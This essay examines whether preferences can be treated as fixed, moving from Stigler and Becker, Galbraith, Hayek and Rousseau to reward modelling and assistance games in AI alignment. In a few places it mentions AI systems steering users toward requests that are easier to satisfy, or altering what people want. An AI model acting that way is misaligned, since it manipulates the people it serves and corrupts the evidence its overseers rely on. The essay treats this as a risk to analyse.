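# Whether human preferences can be treated as fixed when society and imagination shape them

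## What it means to treat preferences as fixed

Economists usually take people's preferences as given. Their models start with what a buyer prefers and work out what the buyer will do. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want, have mostly done the same, building systems that estimate people's preferences and then act to satisfy them. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have argued that society and imagination shape much of what people want. If they are right, a market, a government or a machine that gives people what they want may be satisfying preferences it helped to create.

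Ruth has a three-year-old phone that does everything she needs. On Saturday a friend shows her a new model and some pictures it took at an evening party. By Monday Ruth wants one too, and she asks a shopping assistant on her laptop for the best price. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible targets for an AI system. A week earlier, all six favoured keeping the old phone, but now they differ. Her instruction is to find the best price. Her intention is presumably to get a working phone from an honest seller. Her behaviour, which includes reading four reviews after midnight, reveals that she prefers the phone to the money. If she knew that the pictures looked good more because of the lighting than the camera, she might prefer to keep her old phone. Her interests may lie in paying off a loan. Her values, by which Gabriel means what she or her society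 thinks the assistant morally ought to do, may count against replacing things that still work.

### Desire, preference, value

A desire is a felt want for something, whether or not the person approves of having it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state of mind a desire. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea are side effects. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists two rival theories, one in which pleasure is the essence of desire and one that ties desire to learning from reward. The dispute matters in practice because an assistant that sees only clicks and purchases has evidence about Ruth's disposition to act, but much less about her longing or her slight embarrassment at it.

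A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that this ranking is subjective. If Ruth prefers a new phone to a week at the sea, the ranking is hers, and it differs from the claim that the phone is better. She may desire both, but her preference determines which she chooses when she can afford only one.

A value is something a person considers worth wanting and can use to criticise their own desires. Ruth values thrift, so she can want the phone and think a little less of herself for wanting it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and other reasons, which a bare ranking does not record. This omission matters when a new option appears. Two buyers may rank the same two phones the same way, one because of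 the camera and the other because of the phones' looks, and then disagree about a third phone that is ugly but takes better pictures.

A utility function compresses a whole set of preferences into numbers. It assigns each option a number so that

$$U(A) \ge U(B) \quad \text{exactly when the person likes } A \text{ at least as much as } B.$$

If Ruth ranks her friend's model above her old phone, and her old phone above a cheap new one, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent her preferences. So can 90, 5 and 4, because only the order matters. The method needs preferences that are complete, meaning that she can rank any two options or call them equal, and transitive, meaning that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Real people don't fully meet either condition. The encyclopedia's example of incomplete preferences is someone who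 cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Its usual argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A dealer can charge her ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, and repeat the cycle until she runs out of money.

When outcomes are uncertain, economists calculate expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The sizes of the gaps between utilities then matter as well as their order, but the utilities still don't measure pleasure. Economists once thought they did, until Vilfredo Pareto argued, early in the twentieth century, that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough and that the ranking should come first.

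To learn preferences from choices is to run this machinery backwards, from what a person picks to the numbers that would explain it. Since people make slips, the most common model in AI supposes that a person picks option $c$ with a probability that rises with its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and when $\beta$ is large the person picks the best option almost every time. Ratings work in a similar way. People compare a system's answers, and engineers fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts which answers people would prefer. Optimising then means adjusting the system until its behaviour scores as high as possible on the estimate. The estimate is never the only one available because, as Gabriel points out, many different functions fit the same observed behaviour.

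### Four ways a preference can fail to be fixed

A preference is fixed, or exogenous in economists' terms, when the analyst treats it as coming from outside the process under study and unchanged by it. A preference is endogenous when the institutions, choices or systems meant to serve it have produced or changed it. The same preference can be exogenous to one process and endogenous to another. For example, Ruth's wish for a phone is exogenous to the price-comparison page she opens, but quite possibly endogenous to the phone industry.

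Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a notation that makes the assumption visible. Let $x_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $\theta_t$ a person's preferences, $b_t$ their beliefs, $a_t$ the AI system's action, and $m_t$ the way it presents options and asks questions. Chance aside, their model makes a person's next preferences a function of all five:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(a_t, m_t, \theta_t, b_t, x_t).$$

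What the system does and how it does it therefore help determine what the person wants next. Treating preferences as fixed means setting $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$ for all $a_t$ and $m_t$. This equation can fail in several ways, and even when it holds, something else can be wrong with the preference.

The most familiar problem with treating preferences as fixed is that they change over time. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval than older people do, and that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often take the smaller one when the moment comes. Ruth may no longer care about phones by spring. The remedy is to record when the data was collected, ask again later, and be cautious about long commitments such as two-year contracts. But somebody still has to decide how much Ruth's wishes in spring should count against her wishes now,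 and asking her again doesn't settle that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no easy rule for weighing a person's preferences at different stages of life against each other.

Asking Ruth again does little to help if she forms a preference only when asked. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate but not when they read its mortality rate, though the probabilities were identical. Answers also change depending on whether people choose between options, rate them or name a price. Ruth may rank the new phone highest if the assistant asks about cameras first, but not if it starts with monthly cost. The assistant should therefore ask in several ways and rely only on the rankings that stay the same. If none do, it should record that Ruth has no preference yet.

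Suppose, though, that Ruth's ranking has held steady for years and comes out the same however anyone asks. Society may still have formed it. Perhaps everyone she knows regards an old phone as a sign that its owner is not doing well. Gabriel cites a graver case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which people who have lived with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less. A better survey would not reveal this influence, because the survey already records the preference accurately. One has to find out how the preference arose and judge whether that influence deserves deference. The right response may be to change the person's surroundings instead of satisfying the preference. But a preference is not defective just because it has a social origin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's desire to uphold a norm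 of equality, both of which depend fundamentally on other people. Excluding every preference of this kind would leave Ruth with few beyond basic needs such as food and sleep.

Finally, the system that measures a preference can alter it. The assistant records that Ruth lingered over phone reviews, so it shows her more of them, and she lingers more. After a month, the log contains strong evidence of an interest in phones that the assistant partly created. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how a system that optimises its score across many requests can gain by steering its users towards requests that are easier to satisfy. To address this, designers can restrict how the system may raise its own score, and can withhold suggestions from a random group of users to see what they come to want.

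Kanwal and Tran group this with the framing experiments because they hold that elicitation (any procedure for finding out what people want) always affects how a preference forms. It seems better to separate the two, because a framing effect may vanish when someone rewords the question, whereas an altered preference persists after Ruth closes the laptop. Evidence that wording sways answers therefore doesn't show that measurement changes people.

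### Changed beliefs and changed wants

Much of what seems to be preference change is a change in beliefs about facts. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2024) describe a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won, and then strongly prefers it. She wanted a winning ticket all along. Only a derived preference changed, meaning one that follows from a more basic preference together with a belief. They call a basic preference fundamental if none of the person's other preferences justifies it.

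The arithmetic of expected utility shows how easily an observer who sees only a purchase can confuse a change in beliefs with a change in preferences. In an invented example, Ruth's utilities are 0 for keeping the old phone, 10 for a new phone that takes better pictures, and −5 for a new phone that does not. Before the party she puts the chance of better pictures at 30 per cent. Buying is then worth $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times (-5) = -0.5$, so she keeps the old phone. Her friend's pictures raise the chance to 80 per cent, which makes buying worth 7, and she buys. Her utilities have not changed. Suppose instead that the chance stays at 30 per cent, but Ruth has begun to care about owning the new model for its own sake, so that even a phone with no better camera is worth 2 to her. Buying is then worth 4.4, and again she buys.

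In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do. They propose a model in which preferences can shift without any specifiable change of belief. The arrival of news doesn't settle which kind of change has occurred. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses the taste for company after reading in a letter that someone they loved has died. The letter contained information, but it changed the person rather than giving them a reason based on some deeper preference for solitude.

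The decision theorist Richard Bradley doubts that any preference is basic in this sense, since even preferring chocolate to strawberry depends on beliefs about the circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that justifications have to stop somewhere, because a finite mind cannot hold an endless chain of them and a circular chain justifies nothing. Their reply is plausible, but the distinction requires only that some wants are more basic than others for a given choice, and that one can ask which of them changed.

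A very large study has examined situations like Ruth's. *Peer Effects in Product Adoption* (Bailey, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) used Facebook records covering about 329 million user-weeks in May 2016 to test whether people buy phones because their friends do. Friends resemble one another, so a simple correlation would prove little. The researchers therefore looked for public posts in which people said they had lost or broken a phone, since such accidents make a purchase likely but are unrelated to their friends' tastes. One additional friend with a new phone raised a person's chance of buying one in the following week by 0.04 percentage points, against a weekly average of about 1 per cent. Over four months, the increase was 0.6 points on a base of 14.8 per cent. Both are increases of about one twenty-fifth, which is a small but real effect for any one person.

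A friend's purchase could change a person's basic wants or only her beliefs about phones. The effect on demand for the friend's own brand was largest for cheap, lesser-known phones and smallest for iPhones. A friend's purchase also raised demand for other brands on the same operating system and lowered it for phones on rival systems. Bailey and colleagues attribute the effect on demand mainly to social learning, since people have more to find out about an obscure phone than a famous one, and an urge to keep up should have been strongest for expensive models. They cannot rule out that keeping up plays some part. They also allow that a phone may become more useful when friends can make video calls on the same system, which could raise demand without changing beliefs or basic wants. The study is therefore good evidence that other people affect what a person buys, but weak evidence that they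 affect what she wants for its own sake. This matters for the assistant because if Ruth has a false belief about cameras, it can correct the belief and serve the want she already had, but if she now wants the phone because her friend has one, there may be no error to correct.

### Rousseau, Hegel and the exact question

The philosophical dispute begins with wanting a thing because others have it or will notice it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in the *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755) that life among others gives people desires they would not have alone, above all the desire for others' esteem, which he called *amour-propre*. In *Emile* and *The Social Contract* (both 1762), he looked for an upbringing and a political order under which people with such desires could still be free.

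The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) agreed that society forms desire, but held in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that people become free selves only by recognizing one another. His *Philosophy of Right* (1820) describes how work, the market and public institutions both multiply people's needs and educate them, a process he called *Bildung*.

Anyone who claims that preferences are fixed has to say for which purpose, over what period, and at what level of description. A retailer forecasting next month's sales can rely on a weaker version of the assumption than an assistant that spends Ruth's money or a government that justifies a policy by what citizens want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the assumption for brief dealings that can be separated from their wider social setting, but reject it for an assistant that stays with a person for years. The level of description matters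 because a specific preference can change while the wish behind it stays constant. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or to build, and they may always want to keep warm but only sometimes prefer wood. Ruth's ranking of two handsets changed over a weekend, but she may have wanted good pictures of her friends, and not to be the one with the shabby phone, for decades.

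## The case for taking preferences as given

When Ruth's ranking of two phones changes over a weekend, an economist can conclude that her tastes have changed or look for something else that changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the University of Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued for the second approach. The title is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes." They proposed that economists treat basic tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will be there next year and are the same for everyone. This differs from the usual reading of the phrase, as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste.

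Stigler and Becker defended treating tastes as fixed because they thought it was useful. If economists accept "her tastes changed" as an explanation, they leave the problem to other fields, such as psychology. Ruling that answer out forces them to keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including nonmonetary costs.

### Constant tastes, changing costs

To make this plausible, they moved tastes down a level. On their account people don't get enjoyment straight from the things they buy. They produce it at home, out of goods, time and acquired skill:

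$$U = U(Z_1, \dots, Z_m), \qquad Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S_i, Y_i).$$

The $Z$s are what a person ultimately enjoys, such as the appreciation of music. $X$ stands for market goods, $t$ for time, $S$ for skill and training, and $Y$ for all other inputs. The $Z$s are not sold in markets, but each has a shadow price, which is what the person must give up to produce one more unit of it. The function $U$ stays fixed while skills and shadow prices change.

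Music is their main example of an apparent change in tastes that can be explained with fixed preferences. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Suppose that an hour of listening gives Nora 1 unit of enjoyment when she starts, and 3 units after a year of practice. A unit used to take her 60 minutes and now takes 20. She seeks more of this enjoyment because each unit takes less time, just as people buy more strawberries in June because the price is lower.

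The model also yields a prediction that the phrase "her tastes changed" does not. Say Nora began by listening for two hours a week and getting 2 units of enjoyment. Her new skill lets her get the same 2 units in 40 minutes, so her enjoyment can grow while her listening time shrinks. Her hours rise only if her enjoyment more than triples, for instance to 9 units, which take three hours. Listening should therefore look addictive in people whose demand for musical enjoyment responds strongly to the time it takes. Early listening also builds skill that saves time later, so someone with few years left to benefit has less reason to start.

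Stigler and Becker apply the same model to heroin, with the effect of past use reversed. Each use reduces the euphoria the next dose produces, so euphoria becomes more expensive. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost, doses rise while euphoria falls. A tax should therefore reduce harmful habits only a little and beneficial ones considerably, a prediction economists can check against data.

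Advertising can similarly be explained without a change in tastes. If a good costs $p$ and the buyer expects $g$ units of enjoyment from it, each unit costs $p/g$. If an advertisement leads Ruth to expect 15 units instead of 10 from a phone that costs 600 pounds, the expected cost of a unit falls from 60 pounds to 40, and she may buy the phone though her tastes are unchanged. On this account, the expectation may be correct or incorrect. This doesn't affect sales forecasts, but it matters a lot to Ruth. If the advertisement is false and she gets only 10 units, she has paid 60 pounds for each instead of the 40 she expected.

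Fashion looked like the hardest case, since people seem to want new things merely because they are new. Their answer is that people have a constant taste for social distinction, and that the goods which supply it keep changing. They write a person's distinction as

$$R_i = D_i + h_i,$$

where $D_i$ comes from the social environment and $h_i$ from the person's own efforts. If Ruth starts with 5 from her surroundings and 2 from her own efforts, she has 7. Her friends buy new phones, her surroundings now give her only 3, and she must raise her own contribution to 4 to stand where she stood before. Nothing in her taste for distinction has moved. The account implies that fashion will concentrate on goods that others can see and that wear out fairly soon, which is why it governs clothes and leaves the pistons of a car alone. It also implies that rich countries will pay more attention to fashion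 than poor ones, even if tastes are identical in both.

The taste for distinction may not explain Ruth's purchase, since the evidence of social learning in the Facebook study fits Stigler and Becker's account of advertising better than their account of fashion. That taste, which they treat as constant, is also very close to Rousseau's *amour-propre*. Their theory can explain why this year's phone replaced last year's without explaining where the wish to stand well with others came from.

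### Wants that production creates

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) had already attacked the way economists use given preferences. He did not object to strange or frivolous wants. If demons filled a man with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots every morning, he argued, there would be every reason to find him those goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

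According to Galbraith, production creates wants in two ways. People want what their neighbours buy, and firms pay to create wants through advertising, on which a later edition of his book puts total spending at about $110 billion in 1987. He argued that as a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them, which he called the dependence effect. He concluded that such wants can't be very urgent, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he wants food. He also concluded that economists can no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher, because the extra output may only be meeting extra wants that came with it.

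The best-known reply to Galbraith is Hayek's short 1961 article, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. Hayek already had a reason to take wants as given, having argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy serves ends whose relative importance only the individuals concerned know. He accepted almost all of Galbraith's premise, agreeing that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to desire the rest by seeing others enjoy it. But he denied that learned wants therefore matter less. Nobody felt a need for novels before somebody wrote them, and schools try to instil a taste for literature in the young. If wants created by production were of little value, he argued, literature would be of little value too.

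Hayek seems plainly right about urgency. Nobody asked for spectacles before someone had made a pair, yet short-sighted people need them badly. His reply is less effective against the second conclusion. A teacher may lead a pupil to love Jane Austen, and an advertisement may make a buyer discontented with a phone that had suited her. Each would then rather have what she has been led to want than go without it, so their rankings look alike. But the pupil has gained something she lacked before, while the buyer may have paid to get back to the contentment she started with. Telling these cases apart requires comparing a person's life before and after her preferences changed, and her ranking at either moment doesn't contain that comparison. Hayek could count on his readers to agree that literature is worth wanting, but that is a value judgment, which the rule of satisfying whatever people prefer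 doesn't supply.

Hayek also distinguished between influencing a want and determining it. He argued that every producer tries to sway buyers, but so do its rivals, and the example of friends and neighbours is a stronger influence than any of them. No single firm can therefore decide what a particular buyer will want. He conceded that if a producer could do so deliberately, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". His defence therefore depends on competition among influences, and it covers some sellers better than others. A phone maker is one of many influences on Ruth, while an assistant that selects most of what she reads about phones has far fewer rivals.

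In a related challenge, the economist Harold Demsetz, quoted in Reason's *Advertising and Society*, asked why the tastes an advertiser persuades someone to adopt should be inferior to the old ones, which somebody also persuaded that person to hold. This is a good question for anyone who condemns a want merely because the influence behind it is recent. But it doesn't help us choose between two influences, and a critic could equally conclude that the old tastes need examining too.

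### Who may overrule a want

Many defenders of given preferences care less about whether tastes are constant than about who gets to dismiss them. In a 1972 recollection reprinted by Econlib, the economist Abba Lerner described telling a teacher as a child that he wanted something, to which she replied, "You do not want that." He wrote that her denial that the want was his hurt more than if she had refused him the thing or called it wicked to want it. He felt the same anger whenever people dismissed others' preferences as not genuine because advertising had influenced them.

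If an official or a company's assistant may set aside any want with a bad enough history, almost any want is open to challenge, since nearly all wants have a social history. Someone has to decide which ones fail, and that person gains power over everyone else. Protest does little to check this power, because the protest may also be a product of the bad influence. If the rule is to serve people's wants as they stand, the people concerned can at least notice when someone breaks it. Hayek ended his reply to Galbraith on this point. He thought the dependence effect really served to justify making people spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

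The argument gives a strong reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to overrule someone's preferences. It still allows others to tell Ruth that she is mistaken about the camera, since the decision stays with her. The argument is much weaker when made by someone who shaped the preference in question. A firm that has spent a year making Ruth anxious about her phone has already exercised power over her, and when it then appeals to respect for her choices, it is trying to keep that influence from being examined. Anti-paternalists can reply that competition and free speech are safer remedies than an official censor of wants, and they may often be right, but in saying so they accept that there is a problem to remedy.

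### How learning systems came to assume a fixed preference

AI researchers came to treat preferences as fixed for a more practical reason. They can estimate preferences from many observations more easily if they assume that every observation reflects the same preferences.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each situation is, and the system finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in a 2000 paper, starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Many functions fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so researchers add conditions to pick one. In its basic form, the method searches for a single function that accounts for every recorded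 action, regardless of when it took place.

In 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues turned this into what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine both act to maximise the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the situation $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the machine's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$, so the machine has a reason to watch the person, ask questions and accept correction. In the standard version, $\theta$ is set at the start of the game and does not change.

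Suppose Ruth cares most about either cameras or price, and her assistant starts by giving each possibility 50 per cent. Each evening she opens either the photo comparisons or the price list. She picks the photos 80 per cent of the time if she cares about cameras, and 20 per cent of the time if she cares about price. After two evenings of photos, the probability that she cares about cameras rises to 94 per cent. Then she loses interest in cameras and opens the price list on the next two evenings, which brings the probability back to 50 per cent. Because $\theta$ is held constant, her choices from before she lost interest count as much as her choices since.

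Reward models make the same assumption on a much larger scale. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the formula, known as Bradley–Terry, that engineers usually fit to people's comparisons of two answers, where $r$ is the reward an answer receives:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It is 50 per cent when the difference is 0 and approaches 100 per cent as the difference grows. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probability. This is the previous section's choice rule for error-prone people, with two options and $\beta = 1$. When engineers optimise a language model against $r$, they add a penalty for moving far from the version they began with. Direct preference optimisation,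 a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but, as Liu and colleagues point out, keeps the logistic formula.

Suppose Ruth compares two suggestions for a free Saturday, a long walk and a film. In spring the difference in reward is +2, and she picks the walk 88 per cent of the time. In autumn it is −2, and she picks the walk 12 per cent of the time. If half the comparisons come from each season, she picks the walk 50 per cent of the time overall, and the best-fitting difference is 0. The model therefore treats Ruth as indifferent, although she has a clear preference in each season. More data of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise. Pooling the seasons doesn't recover her average reward difference either. If three quarters of the comparisons come from spring, the average difference is +1, but she picks the walk 69 per cent of the time, and the model's estimate is about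 +0.8.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give this problem a general form. They let a rater's judgment depend on a state $s$, such as strain after hours of distressing material. The reward model then fits the average

$$\bar p(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they act as noise, and a large sample reduces their effect. But if many raters spend months in a similar state that biases their judgments in one direction, a large sample does not remove the bias. The paper proposes this effect as a hypothesis and describes how to test it, but does not measure its size. It notes that data sets often record when a rater made a judgment, but seldom how long the rater had been working or on what.

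Timestamps would help model Ruth's preferences. If the prompt includes the season, one fixed function can assign +2 in spring and −2 in autumn. This resembles Stigler and Becker's approach, which holds the basic function constant and attributes the change to circumstances. It works only when someone has recorded the relevant circumstance.

### Do current systems still pool people's judgments?

Recent accounts suggest that pooling annotators' preferences is still the default, though researchers now dispute it openly. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say that the standard formula implicitly treats all annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, as sharing one preference mechanism. One common fix multiplies the difference in reward by a reliability score for each annotator. This helps with careless annotators, but a positive score can't turn +2 into −2, so it doesn't help with people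 who want opposite things. Other researchers build personalised reward models, which can represent such people but still need a way to detect when a person's preferences change. Liu and colleagues also ask whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's preference or an individual's, which no fitting method answers.

Change within one person gets less attention than disagreement between people. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, among the common sources of error in preference data, and recommends calibration tasks and regular audits. These measures make sense if an annotator has grown tired or forgotten the instructions, but they would do harm if the annotator had learned something, since calibration would pull a considered new judgment back towards the old one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference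 Modeling* (2026) treats the change as real. It notes that experience and new goals can shift one person's criteria, and proposes a model that infers the reward afresh from a few examples of current choices and from response times.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that annotators always have a preference to track. They say reward models learn to predict the majority label, which works reasonably well when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meet those conditions, but judgments of harm often may not. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average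 ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The pooled result therefore depends heavily on which annotators are counted. The inconsistent annotators may not have changed their minds, because people with no settled opinion also answer inconsistently.

Stigler and Becker's theory supports treating a reward model's scores as fixed less than it seems to. They treat tastes for things like musical enjoyment and distinction as fixed, but expect demand for particular goods to change as skill and costs change. A reward model scores particular answers, so holding those scores constant fixes preferences at the level of particular goods, where Stigler and Becker expected them to shift.

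### Can anything refute a constant taste?

A critic may suspect that the theory survives only because nothing could count against it. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an essay that borrows Stigler and Becker's title, Callahan (2001) objects that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would say that their tastes have changed. A defender can always answer that the person has become more skilled at enjoying vanilla, or that chocolate now yields less enjoyment per spoonful. By assuming enough hidden skills and costs, a defender can explain any change of taste this way.

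Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis does not permit direct proof, and they call it "trivial" in the sense that it merely tells economists to apply their usual logic as widely as they can. They also call it demanding, with good reason. An economist who can invoke new tastes at will can explain anything after the event and so predicts nothing. Ruling out new tastes forces the economist to name a cost, which has further consequences that can be checked. If Nora listens more because her skill has grown, then she should do better on a test of her ear, and people whose skill has not grown should not be listening more. A particular explanation like this can be shown to be wrong, even though the general thesis cannot. But it cannot be tested if the only evidence for the skill is the extra listening that the skill was supposed to explain.

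Treating preferences as fixed is therefore a useful rule for research. Stigler and Becker themselves said they would welcome an explanation, from economics or another field, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. The assumption is less useful for deciding what to do for someone. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a bereaved person who lost the taste for company after a death. The theory can explain this as a drop in the enjoyment the person gets from each hour of company, which is enough for forecasting dinner bookings. But a friend deciding whether to keep sending invitations needs to know if the person still wants company and can't enjoy it, or no longer wants it, and the theory's explanation doesn't distinguish between these cases.

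Russell accepts that preferences change. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should begin uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its main evidence. But he also discusses the conflict between a person's present and later selves, and the danger that a machine might satisfy people by altering what they want. He suggests consulting people's preferences about which kinds of change they would accept. This is useful where people have such preferences, and Ruth may well say that she doesn't mind learning from friends but objects to manipulation. Yet she learned where to draw that line from other people, so they shaped her answer too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further than Russell and stop treating preferences as the target at all.

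## Rousseau on comparison, imagination and the growth of desire

Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755; English translation by Ian Johnston, 2006) treats the taste for distinction as something people acquired, whereas Stigler and Becker treated it as a constant. Rousseau wrote it for a prize competition at the Academy of Dijon, which asked where inequality comes from and whether natural law authorises it. He answered with a story in which people start with almost no wants and end up unable to be content unless others think well of them.

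Rousseau proposed to set the facts aside and reason hypothetically, as the physicists of his day did about the formation of the earth. Because he did not offer the story as history, readers can judge it by whether each step would plausibly lead to the next.

### From few needs to the opinion of others

The people at the start of Rousseau's story live alone in the forest. They want food, a mate and rest, and they fear pain and hunger. Rousseau thinks they want nothing more because nobody can desire a thing without some idea of it, and a solitary person has ideas only of things within easy reach. Their wants therefore match their means without self-control. They have desires but hardly any preferences. Even their sexual desire doesn't favor one partner over another, since that would require ideas of beauty and merit and some practice in comparing people.

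In Rousseau's account, wants first grow through habit, without rivalry or an audience. People learn to make stone hatchets, build huts and live in families. Family life brings love between husbands and wives and between parents and children, and it leaves spare time, which people use to make conveniences their parents never had. As they get used to these conveniences, the pleasure fades and they come to need them. It became, he writes, "much more painful to lack them than sweet to possess them." Ruth could come to depend on her phone's torch in the same way even if she lived alone.

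In Rousseau's account, comparison begins when families settle near one another. Young people from neighbouring huts meet often, form ideas of merit and beauty, and begin to prefer one person to another. On this account, preference in the economist's sense is itself a product of social life. The neighbours then start gathering in front of the huts or around a large tree to sing and dance, and each person looks at the others and wants to be looked at too. The best singer, the best dancer, the strongest and the most eloquent win the most regard, which makes them vain and scornful and leaves the rest ashamed and envious. Soon everyone claims respect as a right, and an injured person often minds the contempt behind the injury more than the harm itself.

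Rousseau calls this stage the happiest and most durable period in human life, because people could still make everything they needed single-handed and didn't have to please anyone else in order to eat. In his account, metalworking and farming ended that independence. Metalworkers needed farmers to feed them, farmers needed tools, and nobody would sow a field without some assurance of owning the harvest. Once people owned land, differences in strength and skill became lasting differences in wealth. The rich needed services and the poor needed help, so both had to win other people over. Since looks, wit and talent attracted respect, people had to have these qualities or pretend to have them, and "being and appearing became two entirely different things." Eventually people got even their sense of existing from what others thought of them.

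Rousseau's story is weak as prehistory. Our closest ape relatives live in groups, and nothing suggests that our ancestors ever lived alone as he describes. His evidence for the early stages came largely from travellers' reports about living peoples such as the Caribs, who had languages, families and customs. He partly saw the problem, since he criticised other writers for mistaking such peoples for the original human state.

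Rousseau's account holds up better as an explanation of how wants grow. He separates learning that a thing exists, getting used to having it, and noticing how others regard the people who have it. The Facebook study of phone purchases found evidence mainly of learning. In Rousseau's account, learning widens people's wants but does not yet set people against one another. He thinks the worst trouble arises when people both compare themselves with one another and depend on one another for a living.

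### Two kinds of self-love

In a note to the *Discourse*, Rousseau distinguishes two passions that both look like selfishness. *Amour de soi* is concern for one's own preservation and well-being, which every animal has and which requires no comparison. *Amour-propre* is the desire for standing in the eyes of others, which exists only through comparison. Suppose a colleague walks off with Nora's umbrella. She dislikes getting wet because of *amour de soi*, but it is *amour-propre* that makes her resent being seen as the sort of person whose umbrella one can take. Rousseau's solitary people could rob each other without giving offence, because the loser would regard the theft as a natural event, like a storm.

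The fourth book of *Emile* explains why *amour-propre* can never be content. It makes us prefer ourselves to others and demand that others prefer us to themselves. If Ruth and Nora each rank themselves above the other and want the other to agree, neither can be satisfied, because the other puts herself first. This conflict depends on both the preference and the demand. If each were humble enough to put the other first, both could have the admiration they wanted.

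A simple measure of standing gives the same result for any number of people. Let $x_i$ be what person $i$ has and $\bar{x}$ the average, and let standing be the difference between them. Then, whatever anyone has,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar{x}) = 0.$$

If three friends own phones worth 200, 400 and 600 pounds, their standings relative to the average are −200, 0 and +200. If each then buys a phone worth 300 pounds more than their old one, their standings don't change. A meal is different because all three can have enough to eat. Rousseau says the rich and powerful value what they enjoy only to the extent that others go without it, and that they would stop being happy if the poor stopped being wretched.

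More people can come first when there are more contests. A village that admires singing, strength and eloquence can have three winners, and each may care most about the contest she wins. Rousseau lists wealth, rank, power and personal merit as the main kinds of distinction, but argues that they tend to reduce to wealth, because it is the most immediately useful, the easiest to pass on, and able to buy the others. His argument is stronger for rank and power than for singing, since money can pay for lessons more easily than it can provide a good voice. But he is right that separate contests help only as long as success in one doesn't bring success in the rest.

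### How imagination outruns power

Rousseau's *Emile or On Education* (1762) follows an imaginary boy from birth to marriage under the care of a tutor. It opens with the claim that everything is good as it leaves the hands of its Author and degenerates in human hands. The second book argues that people are unhappy to the extent that their desires exceed their power to satisfy them, and that a being whose powers equalled its desires would be perfectly happy.

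Imagination upsets the balance between desires and powers. It widens a person's view of what is possible and stirs up desires by offering some hope of satisfying them. Her powers grow slowly, through practice and work, but she can form an idea of something better in an afternoon. By the time she gets near what she wanted, she takes her progress for granted and sees further still to go.

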